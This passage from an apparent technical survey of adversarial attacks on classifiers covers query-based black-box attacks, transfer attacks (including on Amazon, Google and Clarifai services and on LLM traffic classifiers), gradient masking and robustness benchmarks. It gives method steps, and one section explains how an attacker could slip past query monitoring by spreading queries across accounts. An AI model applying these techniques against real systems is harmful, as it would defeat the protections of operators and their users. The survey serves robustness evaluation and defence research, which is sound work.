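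*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) is short for zeroth-order optimisation, which uses only a function's values. To avoid computing the full gradient, the attack picks 128 pixels at random in each round, estimates their derivatives with 256 queries and updates only those pixels. For ImageNet, the attacker designs the perturbation as a 32 by 32 colour image and enlarges it to full size, which leaves 3,072 numbers to optimise. For difficult images, the attack later switches to finer grids and concentrates on the regions that have changed most.

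ZOO minimises the Carlini-Wagner objective, which is defined on the class scores before the softmax. Services that return scores usually return probabilities, so Chen and colleagues use the logarithms of those probabilities instead. This loses nothing in principle, because the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two original scores. In practice, the service has to report enough decimal places, because ZOO's trial changes to the image are only 0.0001.

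On MNIST, the untargeted attack fooled the network on every image tested, with an average L2 perturbation of 1.50, compared with 1.48 for the white-box Carlini-Wagner attack. It also always succeeded on CIFAR-10, where the averages were 0.20 and 0.18. Targeted attacks succeeded 98.9% of the time on MNIST and 96.8% on CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues don't report query counts, but on MNIST they allowed up to 3,000 rounds, or 768,000 queries, for each of up to nine values of the constant c.

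The attack was also demonstrated on a photograph of a bagel, chosen because the 32 by 32 version of the attack had failed on it. Before the attack, Inception v3 gave the correct label with 97% confidence. The attack first produced the label "grand piano" in round 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries.

### Estimating it from random directions

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, change all the pixels at once. Their method, natural evolution strategies (NES), draws *n* random directions *u*ᵢ and computes

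∇L ≈ (1 / 2nσ) Σ [L(*x* + σ*u*ᵢ) − L(*x* − σ*u*ᵢ)] *u*ᵢ,

where σ sets the size of the trial changes. Each direction counts in proportion to how fast the loss rises along it.

Suppose the true gradient is (3, 4). Along the direction (1, −1), the loss changes at a rate of 3 − 4 = −1, and multiplying the direction by this rate gives (−1, 1). Along (1, 1), the rate is 3 + 4 = 7, which gives (7, 7). The average of these two vectors is the gradient, (3, 4).

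The answer is exact only because these two directions are perpendicular and equally long, and there are as many directions as features. With a few dozen directions and 268,203 features, the estimate is rough. However, no contribution points against the gradient, so an attacker can make progress even with a poor estimate. For example, (−1, 1) raises the loss at a rate of −3 + 4 = 1, even though its first component has the wrong sign.

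Ilyas and colleagues used 50 trial images for each estimate of the gradient, then used the estimate's sign in projected gradient descent (PGD). Their targeted attack on Inception v3 needed a median of 11,550 queries, about 2% of the number needed to compute one full gradient by finite differences.

A model can also be attacked when it returns only the top class and its probability. The attacker can't see the target class's score unless that class is on top, so the attack starts from a photograph of the target class. It then alternates between pulling the photograph towards the original image and raising the target's probability. A version of this attack made Google's image-labelling service label a photograph of skiers as a dog.

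### Searching without a gradient

Square Attack makes a random change, checks the score, and keeps the change if it helps. As Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, describe it, the L∞ version works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, setting each colour in each stripe to either +ε or −ε at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position, and for each colour set the perturbation inside it to +ε or −ε.
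3. Query the model. Keep the change if it reduces the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring wrong class, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat with gradually smaller squares until the label changes or the queries run out.

For an image 299 pixels wide, the squares shrink from 67 pixels across to 4 over the course of 10,000 queries. The attack keeps the change to almost every pixel at the maximum allowed throughout, because successful L∞ perturbations usually end up there.

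The squares suit convolutional networks, whose first layer applies small filters to each patch of the image. A change affects a filter's output most when it covers the whole patch. A 6 by 6 square contains 16 complete 3 by 3 patches, while a 3 by 12 strip of the same area contains only 10. To attack a ResNet-50 network, Andriushchenko and colleagues needed an average of 401 queries when they changed scattered pixels with independent signs, and 73 when they used single-sign squares.

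The table compares attacks on Inception v3. ZOO's query counts are an upper limit calculated from its 1,500 rounds, and the other attacks' counts are medians.

| Attack | Goal | Size of change | Success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | Any wrong label | Average L2 of 1.20 | 88.9% | Up to 384,000 |
| NES, all scores | Chosen label | L∞ up to 0.05 | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| NES, top score only | Chosen label | L∞ up to 0.05 | 93.6% | 49,624 |
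| Square Attack | Any wrong label | L∞ up to 0.05 | 99.7% | 24 |

The gap between NES and Square Attack is partly due to their different goals, since getting one chosen label out of 1,000 is much harder than getting any wrong one. Square Attack's median also covers only its successful attempts, though it rarely failed here. On another network, VGG-16, its median was a single query, so the random stripes were enough for at least half the images. The attack was harder under an L2 limit of 5, failing on 7.1% of images on Inception v3 and needing a median of 385 queries.

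Random search can also expose gradient masking. Andriushchenko and colleagues used L2 changes of size up to 2 to attack the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist L∞ changes. PGD with 100 restarts reduced the network's accuracy to 59.8%, while one run of Square Attack with 10,000 queries reduced it to 16.7%.

The same difference matters for decision trees. The trial changes that ZOO and NES make are usually too small to cross a threshold, so the estimated gradient is zero. An attacker could use larger trial changes, but wouldn't know how far away the thresholds are. Square Attack changes the input by as much as the budget allows, which probably explains why it broke the XGBoost models that ZOO barely affected in Rajhans and Khawarev's test.

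### Following the boundary with labels alone

If a model returns only labels, an attacker can build a substitute for the missing score. Ilyas and colleagues add random noise to an image 50 times and count how often the model returns the target label. The count rises as the image moves deeper into the target class, so NES can estimate the count's gradient. Each step uses 50 trial images, and each trial image needs 50 queries, for a total of 2,500 queries per step. The attack succeeded on 90% of 100 images, with a median of 2.7 million queries.

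The Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge published in 2017, uses only the model's predicted label, not a score. It starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and moves along the decision boundary, alternating between random sideways steps and small steps towards the original image. It keeps only the steps that leave the image misclassified. Many random steps make no progress, so the attack is slow.

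HopSkipJump, published by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright in 2019, estimates the direction perpendicular to the boundary. From a point on the boundary, the attacker makes many small random changes, adds up those that give the wrong label and subtracts those that give the correct one. Changes parallel to the boundary tend to cancel, so the total points roughly straight into the wrong class. The attacker moves in that direction, then uses binary search to return to the boundary at a point closer to the original. According to Zhang and colleagues, each round takes between 100 and 632 queries.

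### Measuring the distance in each direction

Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, turn the labels into a number that an attacker can minimise. For a direction θ, let D(θ) be the distance from the original input to the nearest misclassified point in that direction:

D(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which *f*(*x* + λθ/‖θ‖) ≠ *y*.

The attacker looks for the direction θ in which the distance D(θ) from the original input to a change of label is shortest. To measure D the first time, the attacker moves along θ in equal steps until the label changes, then finds the crossing point by binary search. Later measurements start from the previous distance, which saves queries. The attacker estimates the gradient of D much as NES does, by measuring D in 20 slightly different directions, and then adjusts θ to reduce D.

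This works on trees because D can change smoothly even though the label does not. Take the two-test tree from the previous section, which gives label A if x₁ is below 0.5 and x₂ is below 0.9. Moving from (0.45, 0.2) in the direction (1, 1) reaches the threshold x₁ = 0.5 after a distance of 0.071. The distance is 0.056 in the direction (1, 0.5) and 0.05 in the direction (1, 0), which is the smallest possible. Each small turn towards (1, 0) shortens the distance, so the attacker can tell which way to turn even inside a box where the ordinary gradient is zero.

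The starting direction still matters. Moving straight up, in the direction (0, 1), changes the label after a distance of 0.7. A slight turn to either side increases this distance a little, because the path still meets the threshold on x₂ first. An attacker who starts there gets stuck at 14 times the minimum distance.

Cheng and colleagues prove that their attack converges if D is smooth enough, but only to a point where the gradient of D is close to zero, such as (0, 1). In an ensemble, D can also jump where a path just misses the corner of a box.

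They compared their attack with the Boundary Attack on 100 images from each dataset. Every attack succeeded, so the table gives the average L2 distance, with the average number of queries in brackets.

| Network | Boundary Attack | Cheng and colleagues | Carlini-Wagner (white-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.11 (143,357) | 1.05 (51,683) | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.150 (220,144) | 0.145 (133,662) | 0.101 |
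| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 3.77 (260,797) | 3.11 (237,342) | 1.94 |

The paper claims similar or smaller distances with three to four times fewer queries. This is roughly true on MNIST, but the saving is much smaller on ImageNet. For targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, the Boundary Attack did better, reaching a distance of 0.221 with 140,572 queries, while the new attack reached 0.230 with 186,753.

Cheng and colleagues' attack on boosted trees trained on MNIST reached an average L2 distance of 0.61 after about 5,000 queries, 0.56 after 12,000 and 0.55 after 32,000. On HIGGS, the distance fell from 0.35 to 0.17 over a similar range of queries. Cheng and colleagues present these results as the first evidence that boosted trees are vulnerable, although Kantchelian and colleagues had already attacked them with exact methods.

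An attack's perturbation may stop shrinking while it is still far larger than the minimum, as the previous section showed for label-only attacks on tree ensembles. The gap was especially wide for a boosted model that classified all ten MNIST digits. Zhang and colleagues found that HopSkipJump's L∞ perturbations on this model were 8.4 times larger than necessary. The perturbations from Sign-OPT, a successor to the attack by Cheng and colleagues, were 13.9 times larger than necessary.

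*Sign-OPT* (2019) reduces the number of queries by testing only whether a small change in direction shortens the distance to the boundary, not by how much. The attacker changes direction slightly, keeps the distance the same and checks the label, which takes one query instead of a whole binary search. If the label is wrong, the boundary is closer in the new direction.

More recent work further reduces the number of queries. Park, Miller and McLaughlin (2024), in *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack*, use a surrogate model to guide a label-only attack and report about five times the success rate of earlier methods, especially with 100 or 250 queries. If the earlier rate was low, most attacks can still fail after a fivefold gain. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) speeds up the search over directions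 and analyses mathematically why it converges faster.

### Would anyone notice the queries?

Queries take time and cost money. Ilyas and colleagues cite a commercial image-screening service that charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that price, their median attack with full scores would cost about $22 per image, and the label-only version about $6,500.

The queries are also easy to spot. ZOO sends pairs of images that differ by 0.0002 in a single pixel. NES sends batches of near-copies whose noise is typically a quarter of one brightness level in an ordinary image file. A service that stored recent queries could look for clusters of nearly identical images and block the account. If the service accepts only 8-bit image files, saving the file would erase ZOO's trial changes, so the attacker would have to make larger ones, which would also make the queries less alike.

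The success rates above don't resolve this objection, because the researchers measured them on models they ran themselves, with nobody looking for repeated queries. The attack on Google's service worked on a commercial system, but it is a single demonstration from 2018.

Detection looks most promising against attacks that need many thousands of queries, such as targeted attacks and label-only attacks. It has far fewer queries to examine against Square Attack, which fooled ResNet-50 with a median of 11. An attacker could also spread the queries over several accounts, so a service that compares queries only within each account might miss the attack.

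## Do samples crafted against one kind of model fool another?

An attacker who wants to avoid sending suspicious queries can craft adversarial samples against a surrogate model and then try them on the target. These samples often fool the target even if it is a different kind of model, but the success rate ranges from under 1% to over 90%. Getting the target to give one particular wrong label is much harder than getting it to give any wrong label.

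### Five kinds of model on the same digits

Papernot and colleagues measured this transferability on MNIST using a convolutional neural network, logistic regression, a linear SVM, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training image.

To measure transfer between models of the same type, the researchers trained five models of each type on separate sets of 10,000 images. They crafted 10,000 samples against each model and tested them on the other four. Samples transferred between logistic regression models more than 94% of the time, and between neural networks at least 49% of the time. The SVMs, trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers were more resistant. The paper suggests that wide margins protect the SVMs, and that the lack of a useful gradient protects the other two types.

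For SVMs and trees, the size of the perturbations could explain the difference just as well. The attack on logistic regression and neural networks changed pixels by up to 0.3. The attack on the SVMs changed pixels by a root-mean-square average of only about 0.054, and the attack on the trees changed only a few pixels.

The main experiment tested whether samples transfer between types of model, using one model of each of the five types, trained on all 50,000 training images. Papernot and colleagues added a sixth target, an ensemble in which the five models vote. Of the samples crafted against logistic regression, 91.43% fooled the SVM, 87.42% fooled the tree and 44.14% fooled the ensemble. The tree misclassified between 47.20% and 89.29% of samples, depending on which model they were crafted against, and the neural network misclassified between 0.82% and 38.27%.

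The ensemble's result suggests that the fooled models often chose different wrong digits for the same sample. At least 78.85% of the samples crafted against logistic regression fooled both the SVM and the tree (91.43 + 87.42 − 100). Most of these presumably fooled the logistic regression model too, which makes three wrong votes out of five. If those votes had usually agreed, the ensemble would probably have been wrong on more than the 44% of samples it misclassified.

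The perturbations in this experiment were large for every source model except the tree. On average, their L1 size was equal to switching about 90 of the 784 pixels from black to white. FGSM used an ε of 0.25, which is easy to see on a digit. The changes crafted against the tree were less than a tenth as large, so the experiment can't show whether trees make worse surrogates than other models.

Papernot and colleagues also report no control with random noise of the same size, so it is unclear how much the samples' success depended on the direction of the perturbations. This matters most for the decision tree, which resisted small changes crafted against other trees but was easy to fool with large changes crafted against other types of model. The tree may be sensitive to any change that affects many pixels.

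### Training a surrogate on the target's labels

An attacker may not have enough data to train a good surrogate. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, get around this by having the target label images that the attacker generates:

1. Collect a small set of typical inputs, such as ten images of each digit.
2. Choose a surrogate that suits the task, such as a convolutional network for images.
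3. Query the target for the label of each new input.
4. Train the surrogate on all the labels collected so far.
5. Make a new input from each existing one by moving every pixel by 0.1 in the direction that raises the surrogate's score for the target's label.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5.

Each round doubles the number of inputs, so 100 images become 800 after three rounds and 6,400 after six. The new inputs lie in directions where the surrogate's output changes quickly, and the target's labels show whether the target's output changes there too. Papernot and colleagues also tried using random noise to choose new inputs, but the surrogates didn't learn from them.

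Samples crafted against an inaccurate surrogate can still fool the target. In an attack on a network trained by a commercial service called MetaMind, the researchers started with 100 digits they had written on a laptop trackpad. The surrogate classified only 67% of MNIST test images correctly, but FGSM samples crafted against it with an ε of 0.3 fooled MetaMind's network 78.72% of the time. Starting with 150 MNIST images instead raised the surrogate's accuracy to 81% and the attack's success rate to 84.24%.

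Copying the target also gives the attacker more control over the success rate. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) explains that an attacker who copies the target can improve the rate with more effort, whereas one who trains a surrogate on independent data relies partly on luck.

In their comparison of model types, Papernot and colleagues made two changes to the procedure. After the first three rounds, they made new inputs from only 400 randomly chosen old ones each round, which reduced the queries for ten rounds from 102,400 to 3,600. They also reversed the direction of step 5 every three rounds, which made the surrogates match most targets more closely. The table shows how often the surrogates gave the same label as the target on test images.

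| Target | Neural network surrogate | Logistic regression surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 82.9% | 67.9% |
| Logistic regression | 83.3% | 78.9% |
| SVM | 77.2% | 79.2% |
| Nearest neighbour | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Decision tree | 48.6% | 41.9% |

The tree was by far the hardest to copy. The paper suggests that this is because a tree isn't differentiable, but neither is a nearest-neighbour classifier, and the network surrogate copied one well. The generated images may also have made the tree harder to copy. Trees trained on MNIST can have thresholds just above zero, so raising black pixels to 0.1 may change the label for reasons that have little to do with the digit. Without the two changes, the network surrogate matched 62.75% of the tree's labels, but it needed far more queries.

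SVM surrogates matched 79.80% of another SVM's labels, but only about 12% of those from the neural network and logistic regression, little better than guessing among ten digits. The cause is more likely to be how the researchers generated inputs for the SVM than a limit of SVMs themselves. A linear SVM and logistic regression both choose the label with the highest weighted sum, so an SVM with the right weights could match logistic regression perfectly. The researchers suggest trying other ways to generate the inputs.

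### The attacks on Amazon and Google

Papernot and colleagues uploaded the MNIST training images to machine-learning services run by Amazon and Google. Each service trained a digit classifier of undisclosed type, and both were about 92% accurate. The researchers then trained surrogate models, starting from 100 test images, and used them to craft FGSM samples with an ε of 0.3. The table shows how many of 10,000 samples fooled each service.

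| Queries | Amazon, network surrogate | Amazon, logistic surrogate | Google, network surrogate | Google, logistic surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with both changes | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

The researchers later found in Amazon's documentation that the service used logistic regression. The 96.19% therefore reflects transfer from one logistic regression model to another, the easiest kind in their comparison. The network surrogate's 87.44% does show transfer between different types of model, but logistic regression is easy to fool. Google had not disclosed its method, but Papernot and colleagues suspected that it also used a simple model.

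The experiments show that an attacker can succeed without knowing the type of model. They are less informative about how vulnerable commercial systems were, because the researchers chose the task and supplied the training data. The perturbations were also large, and the researchers again did not compare them with random noise.

### How closely the gradients agree

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, use a short calculation to explain when samples transfer. Let **s** be the surrogate's input gradient and **t** the target's. Under an L2 budget of ε, the attacker takes a step of length ε along **s**. If the target's loss is roughly linear, the step raises it by

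ε (**s** · **t**) / ‖**s**‖ = ε ‖**t**‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attack would raise the loss by ε‖**t**‖. Success therefore depends on how sensitive the target is, measured by the length of its gradient, and on how closely the surrogate's gradient agrees with it, measured by the cosine.

Suppose the target's gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5. A white-box attack raises the target's loss by 5ε. An attack crafted on a surrogate with gradient (4, 3) raises it by 4.8ε, one crafted on a surrogate with gradient (1, 0) raises it by 3ε, and one crafted on a surrogate with gradient (4, −3) does not raise it.

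With many features, the surrogate's gradient helps an attack even if its cosine with the target's gradient is small. A random direction in an MNIST image typically has a cosine of about 1/28, or 0.036, with the target's gradient. If the surrogate's gradient has a cosine of 0.2, the attack is more than five times as effective as random noise of the same length.

An attack with many steps can also end at a peak that exists only in the surrogate's loss. Demontis and colleagues therefore measure how much this loss varies when they retrain the surrogate on different data. A complex model's loss usually varies more, so they predict that simpler models, such as those trained with a strong penalty on large weights, make better surrogates.

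They tested this on models that distinguish handwritten 8s from 9s. The models were linear and RBF SVMs, logistic regression, ridge classifiers (another linear model), small neural networks and random forests, each in a simpler and a more complex version. They trained the surrogates and targets on separate sets of 5,900 images, never queried the targets, and repeated the experiment ten times.

Except among the forests, the simpler version of each model type was harder to fool and made a better surrogate. Transfer attacks came closer to white-box success when the gradients of the surrogate and target agreed more closely. Surrogates trained on a fifth of the data worked about as well.

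This is better evidence of transfer between SVMs and neural networks than the earlier matrix, because the surrogates and targets shared no training images and every source had the same L2 budget. However, gradient length is only useful for comparing models of the same type. For example, the more complex logistic regression model had the longest gradients but wasn't the easiest to fool.

The calculation doesn't apply to random forests, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere. Demontis and colleagues attacked them with samples crafted against the other models, and small perturbations were often enough to fool them. They found that one tree tested whether a pixel was above 0.002, and the attack changed the label by raising that pixel from 0 to 0.028.

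A decision tree's training algorithm chooses thresholds from values in the data, so if a pixel is nearly always black in one class, its threshold may be just above black. An L2 attack changes almost every pixel, so it is likely to cross a threshold somewhere on every path through the tree. Random noise could cross many of these thresholds too. This supports the suspicion that the high success rates against trees on MNIST come partly from the trees' sensitivity to widespread changes.

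The forests did much better on Android malware, where the attacker could add at most 30 of 5,000 yes-or-no features to an app. Adding so few features is unlikely to affect enough trees to change the forest's prediction.

*Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) reports one proposed explanation for why the gradients of such different models agree, namely that the models learn the same fragile patterns from the data.

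### Why a chosen label rarely transfers

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) studied transfer between five ImageNet networks: three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They used 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. Untargeted samples crafted against one network fooled another between 61% and 95% of the time, with a root-mean-square change of about 23 brightness levels out of 255.

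They also tested random noise as a control, which the MNIST experiments did not. Noise of about the same size as the adversarial perturbations fooled the networks only 14% to 33% of the time, so most of the attack's success came from the direction of the perturbation.

Targeted attacks, by contrast, rarely transferred. The network the samples were crafted against always gave them the chosen label, but another network did so at most 4% of the time. Increasing the change to about 31 levels didn't help. According to *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a later large-scale study by Su and colleagues also found that targeted samples don't transfer between different network designs.

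A sample causes an error whenever it leaves the region in which the target model gives the correct label. Liu and colleagues plotted this region for one photograph and found that its edges were in similar places for all five networks. Getting the target to give a chosen wrong label is harder because the sample has to land in the region for that label, one of 999 wrong labels, and the networks' regions no longer match farther from the original photograph.

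When a sample crafted against VGG-16 fooled two networks, they gave it the same wrong label between 13% and 40% of the time. This is far more often than expected by chance with 999 possible wrong labels, but too unreliable for an attacker who needs a particular label.

Liu and colleagues also found that the gradients of different networks were almost perpendicular, which seems to conflict with the account by Demontis and colleagues. But these networks take inputs of about 150,000 numbers, so a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.0026 with the gradient. A cosine of 0.02 between two networks' gradients would look close to zero in a table, yet a small step along one network's gradient would be almost eight times as effective against the other as a random step of the same size.

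Two models can also share weaknesses even if their steepest directions differ. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) estimate that adversarial samples span a space of about 25 dimensions, and that two models share a significant part of it.

### Attacking several networks at once

A sample that fools several networks is more likely to fool another. Liu and colleagues averaged the probabilities that four networks gave to a chosen label, searched for a perturbation that raised the average, and tested the resulting sample on a fifth network. The table shows how often the fifth network gave the chosen label.

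| Network left out | Best single source | Four sources together |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 4% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 2% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 3% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 2% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 1% | 11% |

The attack on four networks used larger changes, about 30 levels instead of 23, but this is unlikely to explain the gain, since larger changes hadn't helped with a single source. The results for the ResNets probably overstate how well the method works, because two of the four source networks were also ResNets. The results for VGG-16 and GoogLeNet better indicate how well it would work against an unfamiliar design.

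For untargeted attacks, the same approach fooled the fifth network 94% to 100% of the time, with a smaller change of about 17 levels.

Untargeted samples are much less likely to fool other models when the perturbation is small. When Liu and colleagues kept the change below two levels, the samples still fooled the network they were crafted against every time, but fooled other networks at most 16% of the time. A sample just across one model's decision boundary may still be on the correct side of another's.

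Samples crafted against VGG-16 fooled ResNet-50 83% of the time, slightly more often than samples crafted against the other two ResNets, even though those two are closer in design to ResNet-50.

Liu and colleagues also tried their samples on Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service. They didn't know its model, training data or list of labels, and they didn't query it to build a surrogate. Of the targeted samples crafted against four networks, 76% received labels unrelated to the photograph, and 18% received labels close to the chosen one. For samples crafted against VGG-16 alone, the figures were 57% and 2%. The researchers judged the labels by eye, and the changes to the photographs were large. But the test is more realistic than the attacks on Amazon and Google, because the researchers had no part in training Clarifai's model.

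### From decision trees to language models

*Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) extends these tests to large language models that classify network traffic. The researchers crafted samples against an XGBoost tree ensemble, a small neural network and logistic regression, then tried them on eight combinations of language model and dataset.

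Samples crafted against each of the three surrogates (XGBoost, a neural network and logistic regression) transferred to every target. The average success rate was 50.1% for XGBoost and 50.5% for logistic regression. Success varied more between targets than between surrogates. For example, the rates against a version of the language model Qwen3-8B were 28.7% for XGBoost, 39.6% for the neural network and 34.3% for logistic regression.

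The paper concludes that the transfer doesn't depend on using a tree ensemble as the surrogate, but it doesn't establish why the samples transfer. The three surrogates may have found the same weaknesses, or the language models may be sensitive to many different changes. A comparison with random changes of the same size would help distinguish these explanations.

*Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) tests transfer among eight image models, including an SVM, convolutional networks and a transformer. No model was completely immune to samples crafted against the others. However, the paper measures transfer as one minus the target's accuracy on the altered images, so it also counts images the target would have misclassified anyway. The lowest rate it mentions, 0.6%, may therefore involve no transfer.

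Researchers also use transfer to test models that have no gradient. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) attacks a random forest with FGSM and PGD samples crafted against a convolutional network. This is a quick way to find some of the forest's weaknesses, but it cannot show that the forest is robust.

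## Which kind of model is easiest to fool, and can the measurements be trusted?

Kantchelian and colleagues compared seven models on the same images and found that tree ensembles were the easiest to fool, while an SVM with an RBF kernel seemed the hardest. They calculated the exact distance to the closest adversarial sample for the trees, but the SVM's distances come from attacks that may have missed closer samples. The same problem has misled many researchers who tested defences.

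### Seven models on the same digits

Kantchelian and colleagues trained models to tell handwritten 2s from 6s, using 11,876 MNIST images for training and 1,990 for testing. They tuned each model to make as few test errors as possible, then chose 100 test images that every model classified correctly. For each image and model, they looked for the smallest change that flips the predicted label, measuring the change separately under the L0, L1, L2 and L∞ norms.

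| Model | Test error | Distance found |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, L1 penalty on weights | 1.5% | Exact |
| Logistic regression, L2 penalty on weights | 1.5% | Exact |
| Boosted trees | 0.25% | Exact |
| Random forest | 0.20% | Exact |
| Maxout model | 0.20% | Exact |
| Neural network, three hidden layers | 0.25% | Best effort |
| SVM, RBF kernel with γ = 0.04 | 0.25% | Best effort |

The maxout model has 30 linear classifiers for each digit and compares the highest score from each group. This model and the other four accurate ones each made only four or five test errors, so accuracy is not a reason to prefer any one of them.

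Both tree ensembles were the easiest to fool under all four norms. The maxout model and the neural network were about equally robust. Logistic regression was easier to fool with an L1 penalty than with an L2 penalty, because an L1 penalty concentrates the weight on a few pixels, so a small change to one of them changes the score a lot.

For five of the models, including the trees, an integer-programming solver found the true minimum adversarial distance. For the neural network and the SVM, Kantchelian and colleagues used PGD or, under L0, a search that changes one pixel at a time. These methods can miss closer adversarial samples, so the figures for these two models are upper bounds that a better attack could lower.

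The distances for the trees and for the linear and maxout models are exact, so they show that the trees were easier to fool. The neural network's distances are upper bounds, but they are about the same as the maxout model's exact distances, so the network is probably no more robust than the maxout model. The SVM may really be the hardest to fool, or the attack may have worked poorly against it. A better attack seems unlikely to show that the SVM is easier to fool than the trees, because negligible L1 and L2 changes were enough to fool the trees.

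The ranking may not hold for other data. Trees are unusually fragile on MNIST because their thresholds are at pixel values just above black, but the tree ensembles in Zaro's study of network traffic resisted attacks well.

### When the gradient is useless

An attack can fail because no adversarial sample exists within the budget, or because one exists but the attack did not find it, as in gradient masking.

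Suppose a network gives the correct class a score of 12 and the runner-up 10. Multiplying every score by 100 changes no labels, so every adversarial sample still works. But the runner-up now trails by 200, and the softmax gives it a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The correct class gets a probability of exactly 1, so the computed gradient of the cross-entropy loss is zero. FGSM then leaves the image unchanged, and the network's robust accuracy appears to equal its accuracy on unaltered images.

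Defensive distillation, which Carlini and Wagner broke, had much the same effect. In 2017 they also broke ten methods for detecting adversarial samples. A year later Athalye, Carlini and Wagner published *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, which describes three causes of masking and a way around each:

- Some defences include a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding each pixel to a few brightness levels. The attacker runs the defence unchanged to get the label, but replaces the step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.
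- Some make random changes to the image, so the gradient differs from one run to the next. The attacker averages it over many runs.
- Some pass the image through such a long computation that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control. The attacker rewrites the problem in other variables to avoid differentiating through the whole computation.

The same paper lists signs that a measurement may be unreliable. One is that an attack sometimes fails even with no limit on the size of the change, when the attacker could replace the whole image. Another is that an attack succeeds less often with a larger budget. A third is that an attack using only the model's outputs beats one that uses gradients, as when Square Attack succeeded against the MNIST network that had withstood PGD.

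Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective. They say that incorrect claims of robustness most often result from gradient masking and related problems.

Masking can also arise without any defence, as it does in SVMs with narrow kernels. The SVM that Kantchelian and colleagues tested had a wider kernel, with a γ of 0.04, close to the 0.05 at which Han and Rubinstein turned every 1 into a 2. The gradient probably led their attack to the boundary in most cases, but not necessarily to the closest point on it, so the distances measured for the SVM could still be too large.

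### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that researchers would not have to choose and tune their own attacks. It runs four attacks in turn, passing on only the images that the previous ones failed to fool. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the model still classifies correctly at the end. RobustBench, a public ranking of hardened image classifiers, relies on this test. The four attacks fail for different reasons:

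1. APGD with the cross-entropy loss is a strong general attack that needs no tuning.
2. APGD with the difference-of-logits ratio deals with badly scaled scores. (Logits are the scores before the softmax.) The loss is based on the correct class's lead over its best rival, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. For scores of 12, 10 and 7, the ratio is 2/5, or 0.4. Multiplying the scores by 100 gives 200/500, which is still 0.4.
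3. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) moves the image to an estimated decision boundary, as DeepFool does, while pulling it back towards the original. It looks for the smallest perturbation, so it may succeed where an attack that maximises a loss within a fixed budget gets stuck.
4. Square Attack uses only scores, so it can find adversarial samples when the gradient is useless.

This set of attacks suits neural networks best. The first three attacks use gradients, which are zero for a tree ensemble, so only Square Attack remains useful there. The second attack also needs a third-highest class score, so its usual form does not work on a two-class task such as telling 2s from 6s.

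AutoAttack also uses the same procedure on every model. It catches many careless claims of robustness, but testing a defence with an unusual design may still require an attack written for it.

### Testing the attacks themselves

Robust accuracy can be high because the defence is strong or because the attack is weak. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, therefore compared the attacks themselves. They tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, and limited how many times each attack could run the model forwards or compute a gradient. They also kept the best sample found during each run, because many implementations return only the last one.

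For each image, the smallest perturbation found by any attack serves as the best known answer. Cinà and colleagues then plot robust accuracy against the budget for each attack and measure the area under the curve. A lower area means a stronger attack. Its optimality is

(box − attack's area) / (box − best known area),

where the box is the accuracy on unaltered images multiplied by the budget at which the best known curve reaches zero.

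Suppose the model classifies two images correctly, and the smallest known perturbations are 0.1 and 0.3. The box is 1 × 0.3 = 0.3, and the best known area is the average distance, 0.2. An attack that finds perturbations of 0.2 and 0.3 has an area of 0.25, so its optimality is (0.3 − 0.25)/(0.3 − 0.2), or 50%. A score of 100% means only that no other attack in the pool did better, so the true minimum could still be smaller.

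Cinà and colleagues found that very few attacks outperformed all the others, and that different implementations of the same attack could give significantly different results. They also found five programming errors, some of which stopped attacks from finishing. Like gradient masking, such errors make a model look more robust than it is.

#### One budget or many?

AutoAttack measures robust accuracy at a single budget, which can hide large differences. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, trained three copies of a small network on FashionMNIST, one normally and the others partly on PGD samples with an L∞ budget of 0.1 or 0.2. He then attacked all three using 20-step PGD with three restarts.

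| Training | No attack | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 91.6% | 0% | 0% |
| With attacks at 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| With attacks at 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

At ε = 0.1 the two hardened networks look almost equally robust. Doubling the budget opens a gap of 60 percentage points.

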